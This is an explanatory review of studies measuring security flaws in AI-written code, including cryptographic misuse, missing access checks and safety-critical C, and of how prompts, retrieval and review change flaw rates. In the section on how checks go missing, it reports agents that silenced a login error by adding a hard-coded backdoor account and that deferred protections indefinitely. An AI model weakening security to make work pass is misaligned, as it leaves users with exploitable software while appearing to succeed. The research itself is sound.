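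The researchers checked the judge against human experts, who audited 210 programs. About 86% of the judge's decisions were correct. Around 13% of the flaws it reported did not exist, and it missed about 15% of the real flaws. These errors roughly cancel out in the audited sample, so the overall flaw rate may be about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

The audit covered only 210 of the 15,750 judged programs, which is 1.3%, or an average of 30 per model. The paper gives the share as 9.33%, but 210 is 9.33% of the 2,250 programs from a single model. Manolov and colleagues argue that the judge's remaining errors affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between models, since the same judge marked all the programs. That holds only if the judge makes similar mistakes about every model's code, and about 30 programs per model are too few to establish this. The researchers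 also warn that GPT-4o might share blind spots with the two GPT models it was judging. CIPHER is decent evidence that flaws are common in AI-written Python, but a poor guide to choosing a model.

Lu and colleagues' study has better marking but a less realistic setting. They ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, gave it a single attempt at each program and never showed it an error message. Coding agents can normally reason, retry and see error messages, so 59.8% is probably lower than what the same model could achieve in practice.

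It is hard to say how much lower. An agent that compiles its code would find the 61 invalid programs and could repair them. If every repaired program were also secure, the working-and-secure rate would rise to 707 out of 1,080, or about 65%. The 373 programs with a misuse already compiled, so the agent would have to find those flaws by rereading the code or running a test designed to catch them.

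The request may have raised the misuse rate. Lu and colleagues asked for a complete program in a single class, with a main function to test it. Such a demonstration needs a password, and the easiest place to put one is in the code. This does no harm if a developer replaces the password before using the program, but someone who doesn't know to replace it will ship it. The researchers counted both cases as the same misuse. One researcher reviewed all the valid programs alone, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed.

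False alarms of this kind are older than AI-written code. Both Java studies began with CryptoGuard, a static analyser that looks for cryptographic API misuse. *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the alarms CryptoGuard raised on 3,489 open-source Android applications. At least 599 of its 972 reports of fixed keys or passwords were false, because it confused different values that the program kept in the same variable at different times. The same bug caused 1,438 of its 1,510 reports that a key derivation function ran too few rounds.

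Chen and colleagues also object to the rules themselves, because code can match the pattern an analyser looks for and still be harmless. CryptoGuard required at least 512 bits for elliptic-curve keys, although 256 bits is acceptable, and this accounted for 16 of its 30 warnings about short keys. It also flagged any use of ECB, although a library may legitimately use ECB as a component of a safer method such as GCM.

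Detectors can also miss flaws, which makes the measured rate of flaws too low. *Mutation-based Evaluation of Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors* describes a way to test for this by rewriting known misuses in thousands of slightly different ways and checking which ones the tools still catch. In an earlier study, published in 2022, the same team used this method on nine major detectors and found 19 previously undocumented weaknesses that caused the tools to overlook misuse. Mousavi and colleagues cite a test in which CryptoGuard raised no false alarms but found only 49% of the misuses.

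Because of these errors, Mousavi and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both checked the programs by hand, removing false alarms and adding flaws that the analyser had missed. In the 2026 study, the reviewer judged each program before seeing CryptoGuard's results. This should have removed most of the errors caused by bugs in the tool, so the Java figures are more reliable than an analyser's raw output. It does less to address the objection to the rules, because a reviewer who checks a standalone program against a list of forbidden patterns cannot know whether a pattern would matter where someone eventually uses the code.

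### The comparison with human code

Cryptographic code written by people also has a poor record. The 2013 Android survey by Egele and colleagues, which Elsayed and colleagues cite, found misuse in 88% of applications. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) found a misuse in 185 of the 210 open-source Java projects in its collection that used cryptography, also 88%.

These figures do not show that GPT-5.5, at 36.6%, is more than twice as safe as human programmers. An application may use cryptography in many places, and a single mistake anywhere puts it among the 88%, whereas each AI-written program in the Java studies performs one function. Suppose an application uses cryptography ten times and its programmers get each use wrong 20% of the time. If those mistakes were independent, 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of such applications would contain at least one. Programmers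 with a flaw rate of 20% would then appear far worse than a model with a rate of 37%.

*Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications* covers 132,000 applications collected between 2012 and 2016, and its results suggest that third-party libraries were the main source of misuse. One flaw in a popular library can cause thousands of applications to be counted as flawed, even if their own developers made no mistakes. The surveys are therefore a better measure of the risk to users than of developers' skill.

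The figures for human-written code have the same measurement problems. Wickert and colleagues examined the misuses in the projects they studied and rated about 43% as high severity. About a quarter of the alarms about hash functions concerned code that didn't use them for security, such as a program that uses MD5 only to tell files apart. When the researchers reported misuses to the projects, developers answered 22 of the reports, fixing one misuse and dismissing 15. Some of those developers may have been wrong, since a programmer who misuses a library might also fail to recognise the problem. Still, the number of dismissals suggests that many of the alarms were not worth acting on.

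Mousavi and colleagues cite a rate per use, which is a fairer comparison. Hazhirpasand and colleagues examined more than two thousand Java projects on GitHub and found an average of 3.9 uses of Java's cryptographic library per project, of which 2.5 (64%) were misuses. GPT-4 misused the same library in 62% of its programs. Because these rates are close, Mousavi and colleagues suggest that the model was reproducing patterns in the code it had learned from. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because real projects may use a different mix of functions from the benchmark.

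The same survey shows why researchers cannot simply convert between the share of uses that are wrong and the share of projects with at least one misuse. If 64% of uses were wrong and the mistakes were independent, about 98% of projects with 3.9 uses would contain a misuse, but the actual figure was 72%. Mistakes evidently cluster, with every use correct in some projects and nearly every use wrong in others, so a survey of whole applications does not show how often a typical programmer makes a mistake.

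GPT-5.5's rate is not directly comparable with the human rate of 64%, although it looks better. It also covers secure connections, which belong to a different Java library, and the human rate comes from GitHub projects that date from before 2020. People who write such code today have newer libraries and documentation, and many have an AI assistant. The surveys are good evidence that hand-written cryptographic code is not usually sound. A direct comparison would require people and models to attempt the same tasks, and the same reviewers to mark both without knowing who wrote what.

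## Flaws in login, access-control and safety-critical code

The rules for using a cryptographic library, such as never repeating a nonce, are the same for every program. Login, access-control and safety code depends more on rules that each application sets for itself, such as who may see which record and what input the program should refuse. A model cannot look these rules up, and often nobody has written them down. To test this kind of code, researchers usually have models write whole applications or add features to large existing ones.

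### Why a missing check is hard to see

Suppose the clinic lets patients read their records on a website, using this Python code:

```python
@login_required
def get_record(record_id):
    return Record.query.filter(Record.id == record_id).first()
```

The first line turns away anyone who has not logged in. The last line fetches the record with the requested number, but nothing confirms that it belongs to the patient who asked for it. Any patient can therefore read every other patient's record. The repair is one more condition:

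```python
    return Record.query.filter(
        Record.id == record_id,
        Record.patient_id == current_user.id).first()
```

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar example, involving invoices, with an injection flaw. In an injection flaw, a program pastes a user's text into a command, such as a database query, so that the text can change what the command does. This is wrong in every application, so a static analyser can use one rule for a whole programming language: text from a web request must not reach the database unprotected. A weak cipher is even easier to find because its name usually appears in the code.

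The faulty `get_record` has no such line. The same code would be correct in an application where everyone shares all the records, and harmless if another part of the clinic's program had already restricted patients to their own files. A reviewer can call it a flaw only after learning the clinic's policy and reading the rest of the program.

Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source applications and ran two popular static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, on them. Neither found any of the flaws. Both have authorisation rules, but these check for a customary guard such as `@login_required` and do not establish whether it is the right guard for the record it protects. A program may also contain a guard that it never applies. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, which covers a test by the security company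 DryRun, notes that pattern-based tools do not trace whether a program applies its login check to every type of connection.

In November 2025, such a flaw in OpenReview, a website where scientific conferences run peer review, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. Duarte and colleagues report that people who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

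*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) uses a standard industry list to divide permission failures into three levels. In a clinic's web application, a patient might be able to open the page where doctors prescribe drugs, read another patient's record, or change the dose in their own record, which they are allowed to open. Checking the user's role would prevent only the first failure.

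A model can leave conditions out of an access-control policy even when the rules are written down for it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested how well a model translates written rules into a language that computers can enforce. With a single request, the model left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one. In one typical mistake, it turned a rule about "the assigned nurse" into one that admitted any nurse. These policies were still valid, so the computer would accept them.

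The study also counted 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something as wrong. Some of these refused access by default but contained no explicit prohibition, so they would cause harm only if another rule granted the access. The single request was the baseline that the study's method was meant to beat, so a more careful procedure might do better.

### Agents at work on whole programs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, they found a change that fixed a known security flaw. They went back to the version before the fix, removed the feature that contained the flaw, and asked an agent to write the feature again. The request described what the feature should do but not how to make it secure. The projects averaged 236,000 lines of code, and the removed code averaged 175 lines.

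The researchers confirmed flaws by running two sets of tests. The project's ordinary tests checked whether the feature worked, and the tests from the original fix checked whether the old flaw had returned. People reviewed the security tests so that an agent would not fail just for solving the problem differently.

Zhao and colleagues combined four models with three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model edit files and run code. Claude Sonnet 4 with the SWE-agent framework produced the most working features, at 57.0% of tasks, but its features were both working and secure in only 11.8% of tasks. Almost four-fifths of its working features had the flaw. The highest rate of working and secure features for any combination was 12.9%, from Gemini 3 Pro. The agents had these low rates even though their instructions included a general reminder to consider security.

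One task was the password check in Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version takes about the same time in every case, but an agent's version returned immediately in some. An outsider could use the difference in timing to learn which usernames exist. The agent's code was otherwise correct, so it passed the ordinary tests.

These rates do not show that agents are worse than people, because every task comes from a place where a human developer had already made the mistake, as in Asare and colleagues' first Copilot study. SusVibes covers only features known to be easy to get wrong, so its rates also don't measure how often agents introduce flaws into features in general. On the other hand, its tests mostly check for the one flaw that developers fixed, so they could miss others that an agent added.

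In BaxBench, another benchmark, the model writes a new and much smaller program, the server side of a web application. The benchmark runs the finished program in an isolated environment, tests whether it works, and then attacks it. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) explain that a successful attack proves the program has a flaw, but the attacks can miss flaws, so the score is an upper limit on how many programs are secure. They had a model write new tests and attacks for the same tasks, which matched or improved on those written by experts and lowered that limit.

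*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three recent runs of BaxBench, each with 28 tasks. Without security advice, an agent using the FastAPI framework wrote 23 working programs, 16 of which withstood every attack. With Flask, 18 of 24 working programs withstood every attack, as did 17 of 26 when the model answered directly instead of working as an agent. The share of tasks that produced a working and secure program therefore ranged from 57% to 64%.

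These rates are far above the 12.9% in SusVibes, but differences in the tasks explain much of the gap. An agent writing a new program doesn't have to learn the conventions of older code, and BaxBench did not choose its tasks on the basis that a developer had failed at them. The model may also have been better. An agent's score on small new programs is therefore a poor guide to its performance on large existing ones.

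Another benchmark, *BackendForge* (2026), tests Python services against requirements that the model can see. Models got many individual operations right but struggled with checking input, enforcing permissions and keeping data consistent. In the *SecProbe* benchmark, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked nine leading models to find and repair flaws planted in complete projects. A repair counted only if the program still worked and the attacks failed. The best combination of model and framework succeeded in 28.33% of the tasks, which the researchers had made deliberately hard.

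Benchmarks that test single functions can overlook missing permission checks entirely. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 98 tasks based on real flaws at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Thirteen test for injection into a database query (SQL injection), but none tests for a missing permission check, so a model could get a perfect score and still write the clinic's faulty `get_record`. Such a task would be hard to write because a single function rarely shows which user owns which data.

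### Do agents avoid injection but fail at authorisation?

In December 2025, CSO Online reported that coding agents avoided injection flaws but failed at authorisation in a test by Tenzai, a company with its own AI hacking agent. Five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin) each built the same three web applications from identical prompts, 15 in total. The prompts named the technology to use but gave no security advice.

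The testers looked for flaws with three static analysers and two AI agents, and a person verified every finding, according to their talk summary for AppSec Day Israel (2026). The summary reports 70 flaws, while SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69.

None of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. In cross-site scripting, a page shows one user's text in a way that makes it run as code in another user's browser. The testers think the agents did well because both problems have standard remedies. The agents prevented SQL injection by sending user input to the database separately from the command. They often failed to clean up text before displaying it, but the framework did so automatically.

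The agents handled simple permissions reasonably well but struggled with more complex rules, even though the prompts explained them in detail. Four of the five also wrote code that let customers order a negative number of items, which the prompts had not ruled out. The agents almost never tried to limit repeated login attempts, a common defence against password guessing.

One result fits neatly into neither injection nor authorisation, and it suggests that what matters is whether a flaw has a generic remedy. Tenzai included a feature in which the server fetches a web address that a user supplies, and all five agents let an attacker choose any address. As in an injection flaw, user input reaches a dangerous operation. But no framework can supply the remedy by default, because only the application's owner knows which addresses the server should visit.

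Fifteen applications are also too few to show that injection flaws have disappeared. If 18% of applications like these had such a flaw, a test of 15 would find none about 5% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the applications covered only three designs.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined a much larger sample of 200 publicly accessible web applications written almost entirely by agents, mainly Claude Code and Lovable. AI auditors produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. After further checks, including harmless probes of the running websites, the researchers kept 1,186 flaws that two people had each judged exploitable.

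| Type of flaw | Number found | Share of the 200 applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 339 | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 54.0% |
| Login and identity | 176 | 51.5% |

Access control was the largest category, which is consistent with Tenzai's test, but more than half the applications had an injection flaw. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference from Tenzai's count of zero. The injection category is broader than the two types Tenzai highlighted, and these applications had gone through many rounds of changes with whatever tools their makers chose. In one application, the agent inserted text from an outside service into the page without first making it safe. The reported finding therefore holds for programs that use a framework's protections throughout, but not for AI-written applications in general.

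Short programs also contain many injection flaws. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 programming requests in five areas and checked the 3,500 results with their own company's tool. It flagged 56% of the programs that handled user input for database queries, file paths or system commands. It also flagged 44% of the authentication programs. The requests for those programs covered password storage, login tokens and session management, but not which users may see which records.

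Counts like these depend heavily on how researchers confirm a flaw. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had Claude Code review nine AI-written office scripts and told it to list no more than five flaws in each. It listed 45, the maximum, so the total mostly reflects the limit. Deng and colleagues were stricter, requiring two people to agree.

### How the checks go missing

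Deng and colleagues also read the code and its history to work out how each flaw arose. In 658 of the 1,186 cases, the program broke a security rule that the user had not mentioned, such as enforcing permissions on the server. But in other cases the agent had known about the rule at some point:

- In 110 cases, it applied a protection in one place but not in others. One agent added a check to a new group of functions and left 11 older ones open.
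- In 100 cases, it weakened a protection to make an error go away. One agent dealt with a login error by adding a second way in, with a fixed username and password.
- In 50 cases, it postponed a protection and never returned to it. One login page had a note to add the password check later, and the application went online without it.

All three applications would have seemed fine to their owners, who could log in and use them. The first mistake also becomes more likely as a program grows, because each new function is another place to forget the check. In a test by the security company Xint, missing checks on individual records made up 11% of the flaws found in small new applications but 28% in a larger existing one, according to SecurityWeek. This fits the explanation, though a fall in other types of flaw could also have raised the share.

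Much login code follows published standards, while the rest depends on the application. Models tend to do better on the standard part. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared AI-written programs with popular human answers on a programming help site. For OAuth sign-in, the models reliably added PKCE, the one-time secret that protects the authorization code, while the human answers left it out. The human answers may simply be old, since the example printed in the study was written for Python 2, a long-outdated version.

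The models lost this advantage by writing another secret, the application's own password for the sign-in service, into the same file. It was only a placeholder to make the program complete, like the passwords in the Java test programs, but a user who replaces it with the real secret puts that secret in the code.

*The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh et al., 2026) checked AI-written login code against a list of requirements. Every version ended the user's session at logout, but only some set the option that stops a browser from sending the session cookie over an unencrypted connection. Users would notice if the session didn't end at logout, but not if the cookie option were missing.

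### Code that can injure people

Functional safety means preventing faults in products such as car brakes, infusion pumps and industrial presses from injuring people. These faults can cause harm without an attacker. Manufacturers often require safety-critical code to follow a coding standard. The best known is MISRA, a set of guidelines for C and C++ that began in the British motor industry.

C allows many operations whose result the language does not define, such as reading past the end of an array. The MISRA C guidelines restrict programmers to a more predictable part of the language. For example, they forbid functions that call themselves, which can exhaust a small device's memory, and requests for extra memory while a program runs, which may fail. Static analysers can check many of the rules. A team may depart from most of them if it records a good reason.

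Umer compared C++ code from five models and found that none wrote fully compliant code. A single minor violation is enough to fail, and in a real project the analyser would list the violations for the programmer or agent to correct. The result is more worrying if someone uses a model's first answer without running an analyser.

Blain and Noiseux tested ordinary C code and found faults of the kind MISRA is meant to prevent. Their tool flagged 87% of the integer-arithmetic programs and 67% of the memory-allocation programs. Typically, a program calculated how much memory it needed without checking whether the result was too large for the computer to represent. It could then reserve too little memory and write past the end of it.

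For 1,055 of the flagged programs, a solver called Z3 found a specific value that would trigger the fault. The other 900 or so only matched a suspicious pattern. Blain and Noiseux call the 1,055 cases proven exploitable, which is too strong because the solver shows only that a formula can go wrong, not that the value could ever reach the program. The formula in their example also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most modern PCs would use 64 bits for this calculation. The assumption is more realistic for the small processors in many machines and vehicles. Four of the C programs did fail when the researchers ran them with such values.

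These percentages are not rates for safety-critical code. One request was for a function that allocates memory at run time, which MISRA forbids, so even a flawless answer would break the standard.

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. Each pair had a function from an open-source project and a version that a model wrote from its description. In Python and Java, a static analyser raised more security warnings about the AI-written code, and more serious ones. In C, it raised fewer serious warnings about memory in the AI-written code than in the human code. But the AI-written functions were about half as long and had half as many branches, so they may have drawn fewer warnings partly because they handled fewer unusual situations. In software that controls a pump or a brake, an unhandled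 situation can injure someone.

Compliance with MISRA makes a program less likely to crash or behave unpredictably, but it does not show that the program does the right thing. If a nurse entered a dose in micrograms and the pump's software read it as milligrams, the patient would receive a thousand times too much from a program that could satisfy every MISRA rule. Software with no upper limit on the dose could also pass. Like the missing ownership check at the clinic, a missing limit leaves no faulty line for an analyser to find, and the correct limit comes from medicine, not from the code. The agents that accepted negative orders in Tenzai's test made the same kind of omission in an online shop.

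Under safety standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62304 for medical software, manufacturers have to identify what could hurt someone, write requirements to prevent it, and show that the finished software meets them. Following a coding standard is one part of that process, and an AI-written program that passes a MISRA check still has to go through the rest of it.

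## Whether newer models and better instructions reduce the flaws

Newer models and better instructions both reduce the flaws to some extent. GPT-5.5 misuses Java's security libraries much less than GPT-4 did, but models have improved faster at writing working code than at writing secure code. Instructions help most when they name the mistake to avoid, so they are of little use to people who don't know what the mistakes are.

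### One test repeated since 2025

Veracode, the security company whose cryptography test checked only the choice of algorithm, has repeated the same test since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, with five tasks for each of four flaws in each language. The flaws are weak cryptographic algorithms, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and log injection, in which a program writes a user's text to its log without cleaning it first. The model completes a function from a comment that describes the job and does not mention security. Veracode then checks the result with its own static analyser. The company sells code scanning, so it has a commercial reason to report that AI-written code needs scanning.

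Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 55% in the company's first report and 56% a year later. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 68%, while six of the eleven models scored between 50% and 53%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Syntax improved much more, since only about half of the programs had correct syntax in 2023 and nearly all do now.

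In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain in its test, with an average score of 62% and a record 73% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. The announcement gives the previous record as 68%, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. The best score therefore rose by only one percentage point in a year, which is less than one of the test's 80 tasks. Anthropic's models improved more. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in the summer, 11 points (about nine tasks) below Opus 5.5.

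The rise in the average is harder to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, noticed that Veracode's results for individual flaws do not add up to the headline figure. Earlier rounds have the same problem:

| Share of tasks passed | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic algorithms | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
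| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Simple average of these four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Veracode's headline average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

The published design has 20 tasks for each flaw, so the headline figure and the simple average in the last two rows should match. But the headline figure is higher in every round, and between July and October it rose by six points while the simple average rose by about one.

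A plausible explanation is that the two rows cover different models. In July, Veracode also reported averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose models. If those groups together include every model, the overall average cannot be 56%. The breakdowns may pool all the models tested since the series began, while the headline covers only the latest ones. In that case, the flat results for each flaw would come mostly from older models and would be weak evidence of whether the newest ones have improved at cryptography.

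As Vonk points out, Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so adding stronger models could by itself raise the average.

The cryptography score would be a poor measure of progress even if the same models were tested each time. It is already close to 90%, and better handling of keys and nonces would not raise it.

Models got a little better at preventing cross-site scripting but not log injection. This fits the pattern in Tenzai's test of coding agents, since only cross-site scripting has a standard remedy. Preventing log injection requires tracing a user's text through the program to the log file. Vonk reports that Veracode's co-founder Chris Wysopal told TechTarget he thinks the gains in cross-site scripting do not yet show that models can trace where input goes.

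Java remains the weakest of the four languages. Its pass rate rose only from 29% in spring to 31% in October. Veracode suspects that models have learned too much from old Java code, written before modern security practices. More generally, it argues that developers of AI models reward code that works, and that insecure code often works as well as secure code.

### Working code and secure code

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a July 2026 study that measured both whether code worked and whether it was secure. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

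The models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of the answers were both working and secure. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the working answers contained the flaw that the task was designed to expose.

These figures are consistent with some improvement in security. Some of the tasks came from SusVibes, the benchmark of large existing projects on which Zhao and colleagues' best agent produced working and secure features only 12.9% of the time. The rest came from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short pieces of code. If the range of 24% to 36% covers both benchmarks, easier tasks and newer models may each account for part of the difference from 12.9%.

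The Java tests show a clearer improvement. In 2023, ChatGPT misused Java's security libraries in about 70% of its valid programs. In 2026, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did so in 36.6%. Most of this drop is probably real. The newer test covered fewer functions, but that matters little because GPT-4's misuse rate on the same twelve was 66%. The newer test also doesn't seem to have been much easier, since the older Llama 3.3 did almost as badly on it as GPT-4 had done.

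The Java results are compatible with Veracode's flat cryptography score because the Java researchers also counted fixed salts, hard-coded passwords and missing hostname checks. GPT-4's successors had much more room to improve on those flaws than on the choice of algorithm.

### Asking for secure code

The simplest instruction is a general request for security. Lu and colleagues told the models to act as a senior software engineer, to "always produce secure, modern code" and to avoid outdated algorithms and modes. GPT-5.5's misuse rate fell from 36.6% to 17.7%, while Llama's fell by only 5.2 points, to 53.3%. Writing such an instruction requires no knowledge of cryptography, yet it roughly halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate, which suggests that the model could already avoid many of its mistakes but did not do so by default.

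Kabanov found that a reminder to follow security best practice helped less in larger programs. On tasks in existing projects, it raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure by 1 to 8 percentage points. In SusVibes, the secure version often depends on details of the surrounding project, so a general reminder gives the model less useful information.

Manolov and colleagues added more specific requirements to their requests, which might include authenticated encryption, a fresh nonce for each message, or a ban on outdated hash functions. The share of flawed programs fell only from 74.2% to 71.7%, though these requirements should have helped more than a general reminder. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved most, from 85.7% to 78.5%, while two of the seven models did slightly worse than with a plain request.

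The overall rate understates the benefit of the specific instructions. Each task had a target flaw, which these instructions often prevented, but the judge counted a program as flawed if it had any of 58 flaws. If a program had both a fixed nonce and an unprotected key, an instruction that corrected only the nonce would make the program safer without changing the rate.

The two studies' requests also differed. Manolov and colleagues' plain wording already asked for production-ready code, while Lu and colleagues' asked for a program with a main function to test it. Adding the security line may also have signaled to GPT-5.5 that the code was not for a demonstration.

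Oddly, GPT-5.1 Codex wrote flawed programs more often when the request contained security requirements (73.7%) than when it contained a harmful suggestion (65.3%). The requirements may have led the model to write longer programs with more places for a mistake, but the judge's errors could also have contributed. Either way, the result is a reason not to read much into small differences in this benchmark.

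### Asking the model to think first

Another approach is to have a model reason about security before it writes code, which Elsayed and colleagues tried in their Rust study. Each model first had to explain what distinguishes GCM from other methods, what GCM's most critical security requirement is, and how to generate keys and nonces securely. The models answered correctly, but only 6.7% of their encryption programs compiled, compared with 35% for plain requests.

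This is only weak evidence that thinking makes code less secure, because a failure to compile is fairly harmless and the 60 programs came from only six combinations of model and cipher. The result does show that knowing the rule about nonces is a separate skill from knowing which functions a particular version of a library provides.

To address this problem, Elsayed and colleagues also wrote a prompt that paired each mistake with a correction and gave the exact name of the function to use, such as the one that generates a fresh nonce. The person writing such a prompt must already know the mistakes and the library.

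Reasoning models did better than other models in Veracode's July 2026 results, passing 56% of the tasks compared with 51%. TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports a wider gap within the GPT-5 family, where the reasoning models scored 70% or more and GPT-5-chat, which does not reason, scored 52%. Veracode suggests that reasoning acts as an internal code review.

That may be right, but the models in these comparisons could differ in other ways. TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have trained the GPT-5 reasoning models on more secure code, or taught them explicitly to consider security. A better test would vary the amount of reasoning within the same model. In Kabanov's study, which comes closer to this, asking the models to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions. More reasoning therefore does not reliably improve security, at least when it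 is not directed at a particular risk.

### Giving the model reference material

An assistant can use retrieval, which means looking up relevant guidance and adding it to the request, instead of relying on what the model learned in training. Lu and colleagues built a collection of 2,954 passages, mostly official Java documentation and developer guides, along with 20 secure code examples and 13 short descriptions of common misuses. For each task, a search program picked the five passages that best matched the request. The researchers tested four search programs on the whole collection, then tested one of them on a single type of material at a time.

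| What the model received | GPT-5.5 misuse rate | Llama 3.3 misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| A general security instruction | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Library documentation | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Official developer guides | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Secure code examples | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Descriptions of common misuses | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| The whole collection, with the best search program | 5.6% | 25.8% |

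The kind of guidance made a large difference. Library documentation, which mainly explains what each function does, helped GPT-5.5 no more than the one-line security instruction. Secure examples helped both models considerably, perhaps because a model can copy a complete solution, including the parts nobody asked for.

GPT-5.5 avoided all 13 kinds of misuse that the reviewer looked for in 1,016 valid programs, but it had been given a description of each kind, taken from Mousavi and colleagues' earlier study. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this result cannot show whether the model would also avoid mistakes that had not been described to it.

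The same problem affects the 5.6% result, though less severely. The misuse descriptions made up less than half a percent of the whole collection but about 14% of the passages the search program picked for that result. The results for developer guides and code examples better indicate how much ordinary reference material can help. With these sources, GPT-5.5's misuse rate was 10.5% to 14.0%, still far below the 36.6% it had without help.

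Guidance can also make a model's code fail more often. With only the official guides, the share of valid programs from Llama dropped from 90.1% to 79.9%. GPT-5.5 did not have this problem. With the misuse descriptions, it wrote valid programs 94.1% of the time, about as often as with no help. None of these contained a listed misuse, so 94.1% of all its programs both worked and were secure, compared with 59.8% for plain requests.

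These results cover twelve functions and small standalone programs. When the researchers estimated how much the results depended on the choice of tasks, GPT-5.5 clearly did better with every kind of help they tested than with the plain request. They could not show that particular types of guidance suited one model better than the other.

### Reviewing the code afterwards

Kabanov got the best results by adding separate steps for security. When the models first had to write a threat model, describing possible attacks and defences, the working-and-secure rate rose to between 43% and 49%. With a security review after the code was complete, it reached 47% to 56%.

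The extra steps use four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. That would usually be acceptable for a small but critical piece of code, such as the clinic's encryption. But about half of the tasks still ended without a working and secure answer, so a user who ran the extra steps could easily trust the result too much.

A security review seems more likely to catch a flaw that is visible in the code than a missing safeguard. In a 2026 trial by Mousavi and colleagues, a follow-up request for a security review corrected outdated protocol settings in 13 of 14 cases. When a sign-in program lacked the safeguard PKCE, the same kind of request never led to it being added. A reviewer can see an outdated setting in the code, but can notice a missing safeguard only by knowing that it should be there.

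Agents routinely revise their code. Error messages help them fix code that fails, but do not reveal a missing PKCE check. Revision should therefore raise the share of programs that work more than the share that are secure, unless one of the steps looks specifically for security flaws.

Veracode says it tested models alone, without the tools, safeguards and human review that may surround an agent, so its scores for the newest models do not measure how well they perform as agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol might do better than 73% if they could revise their work, or worse in a large existing program, where the secure solution depends on code far from the function they are writing.

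### Do models only do what they are told?

Lu and colleagues suspect, as do Manolov and colleagues, that models satisfy the requirements stated in a request but fill in the unstated ones unreliably. On this view, instructions work by stating requirements that the request would otherwise leave out, and they protect only against the mistakes they mention.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that unstated requirements cause the flaws. GPT-5.5 did worst on functions that require several unstated decisions, and it made no detected mistakes when the guidance listed them all. The effect of the general security instruction is harder to explain this way, because it covered avoiding outdated algorithms but not salts, passwords or hostname checks. It may have led the model to apply requirements it had already learned.

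Kabanov's audit is the main evidence against the explanation that models omit defences because nobody mentions them. In several cases, a model described exactly the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. Kabanov concludes that models have trouble applying their security knowledge, and an executive at Checkmarx made the same argument. The explanation could still hold if a remark in a model's notes is less binding than an instruction from the user.

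That reply does not explain the result for Llama, which received the descriptions of common misuses in the request and still misused the libraries in 29.5% of its valid programs. The search program may have failed to pick the relevant description for some tasks, but GPT-5.5 received the same passages and made none of the mistakes. Evidently, some models violate requirements even when they are stated. The agents in Tenzai's test also broke complicated permission rules that the prompts had explained in detail.

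Incomplete instructions and the models' limited ability probably both contribute to the flaws. Models leave out some protections because nobody asked for them, which better instructions can address. They also fail to apply other protections even after naming them, and fixing that requires a more capable model or a check on the finished code.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether a list of misuses makes a model more careful in general or only helps it avoid the listed mistakes. Researchers would describe half the misuses to the model and count how often it made the mistakes in each half. If the unlisted mistakes also became rarer, the list would have made the model more careful in general.

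Programmers who do not know the requirements benefit most from help that someone else can supply. The clinic's programmer could not have asked for a unique nonce but could have asked for secure code in general terms. The company that makes the assistant could go further and add secure examples and a list of common misuses to every request that involves encryption. Experts would need to write that material only once, because the rules for using a cryptographic library are the same for every program.

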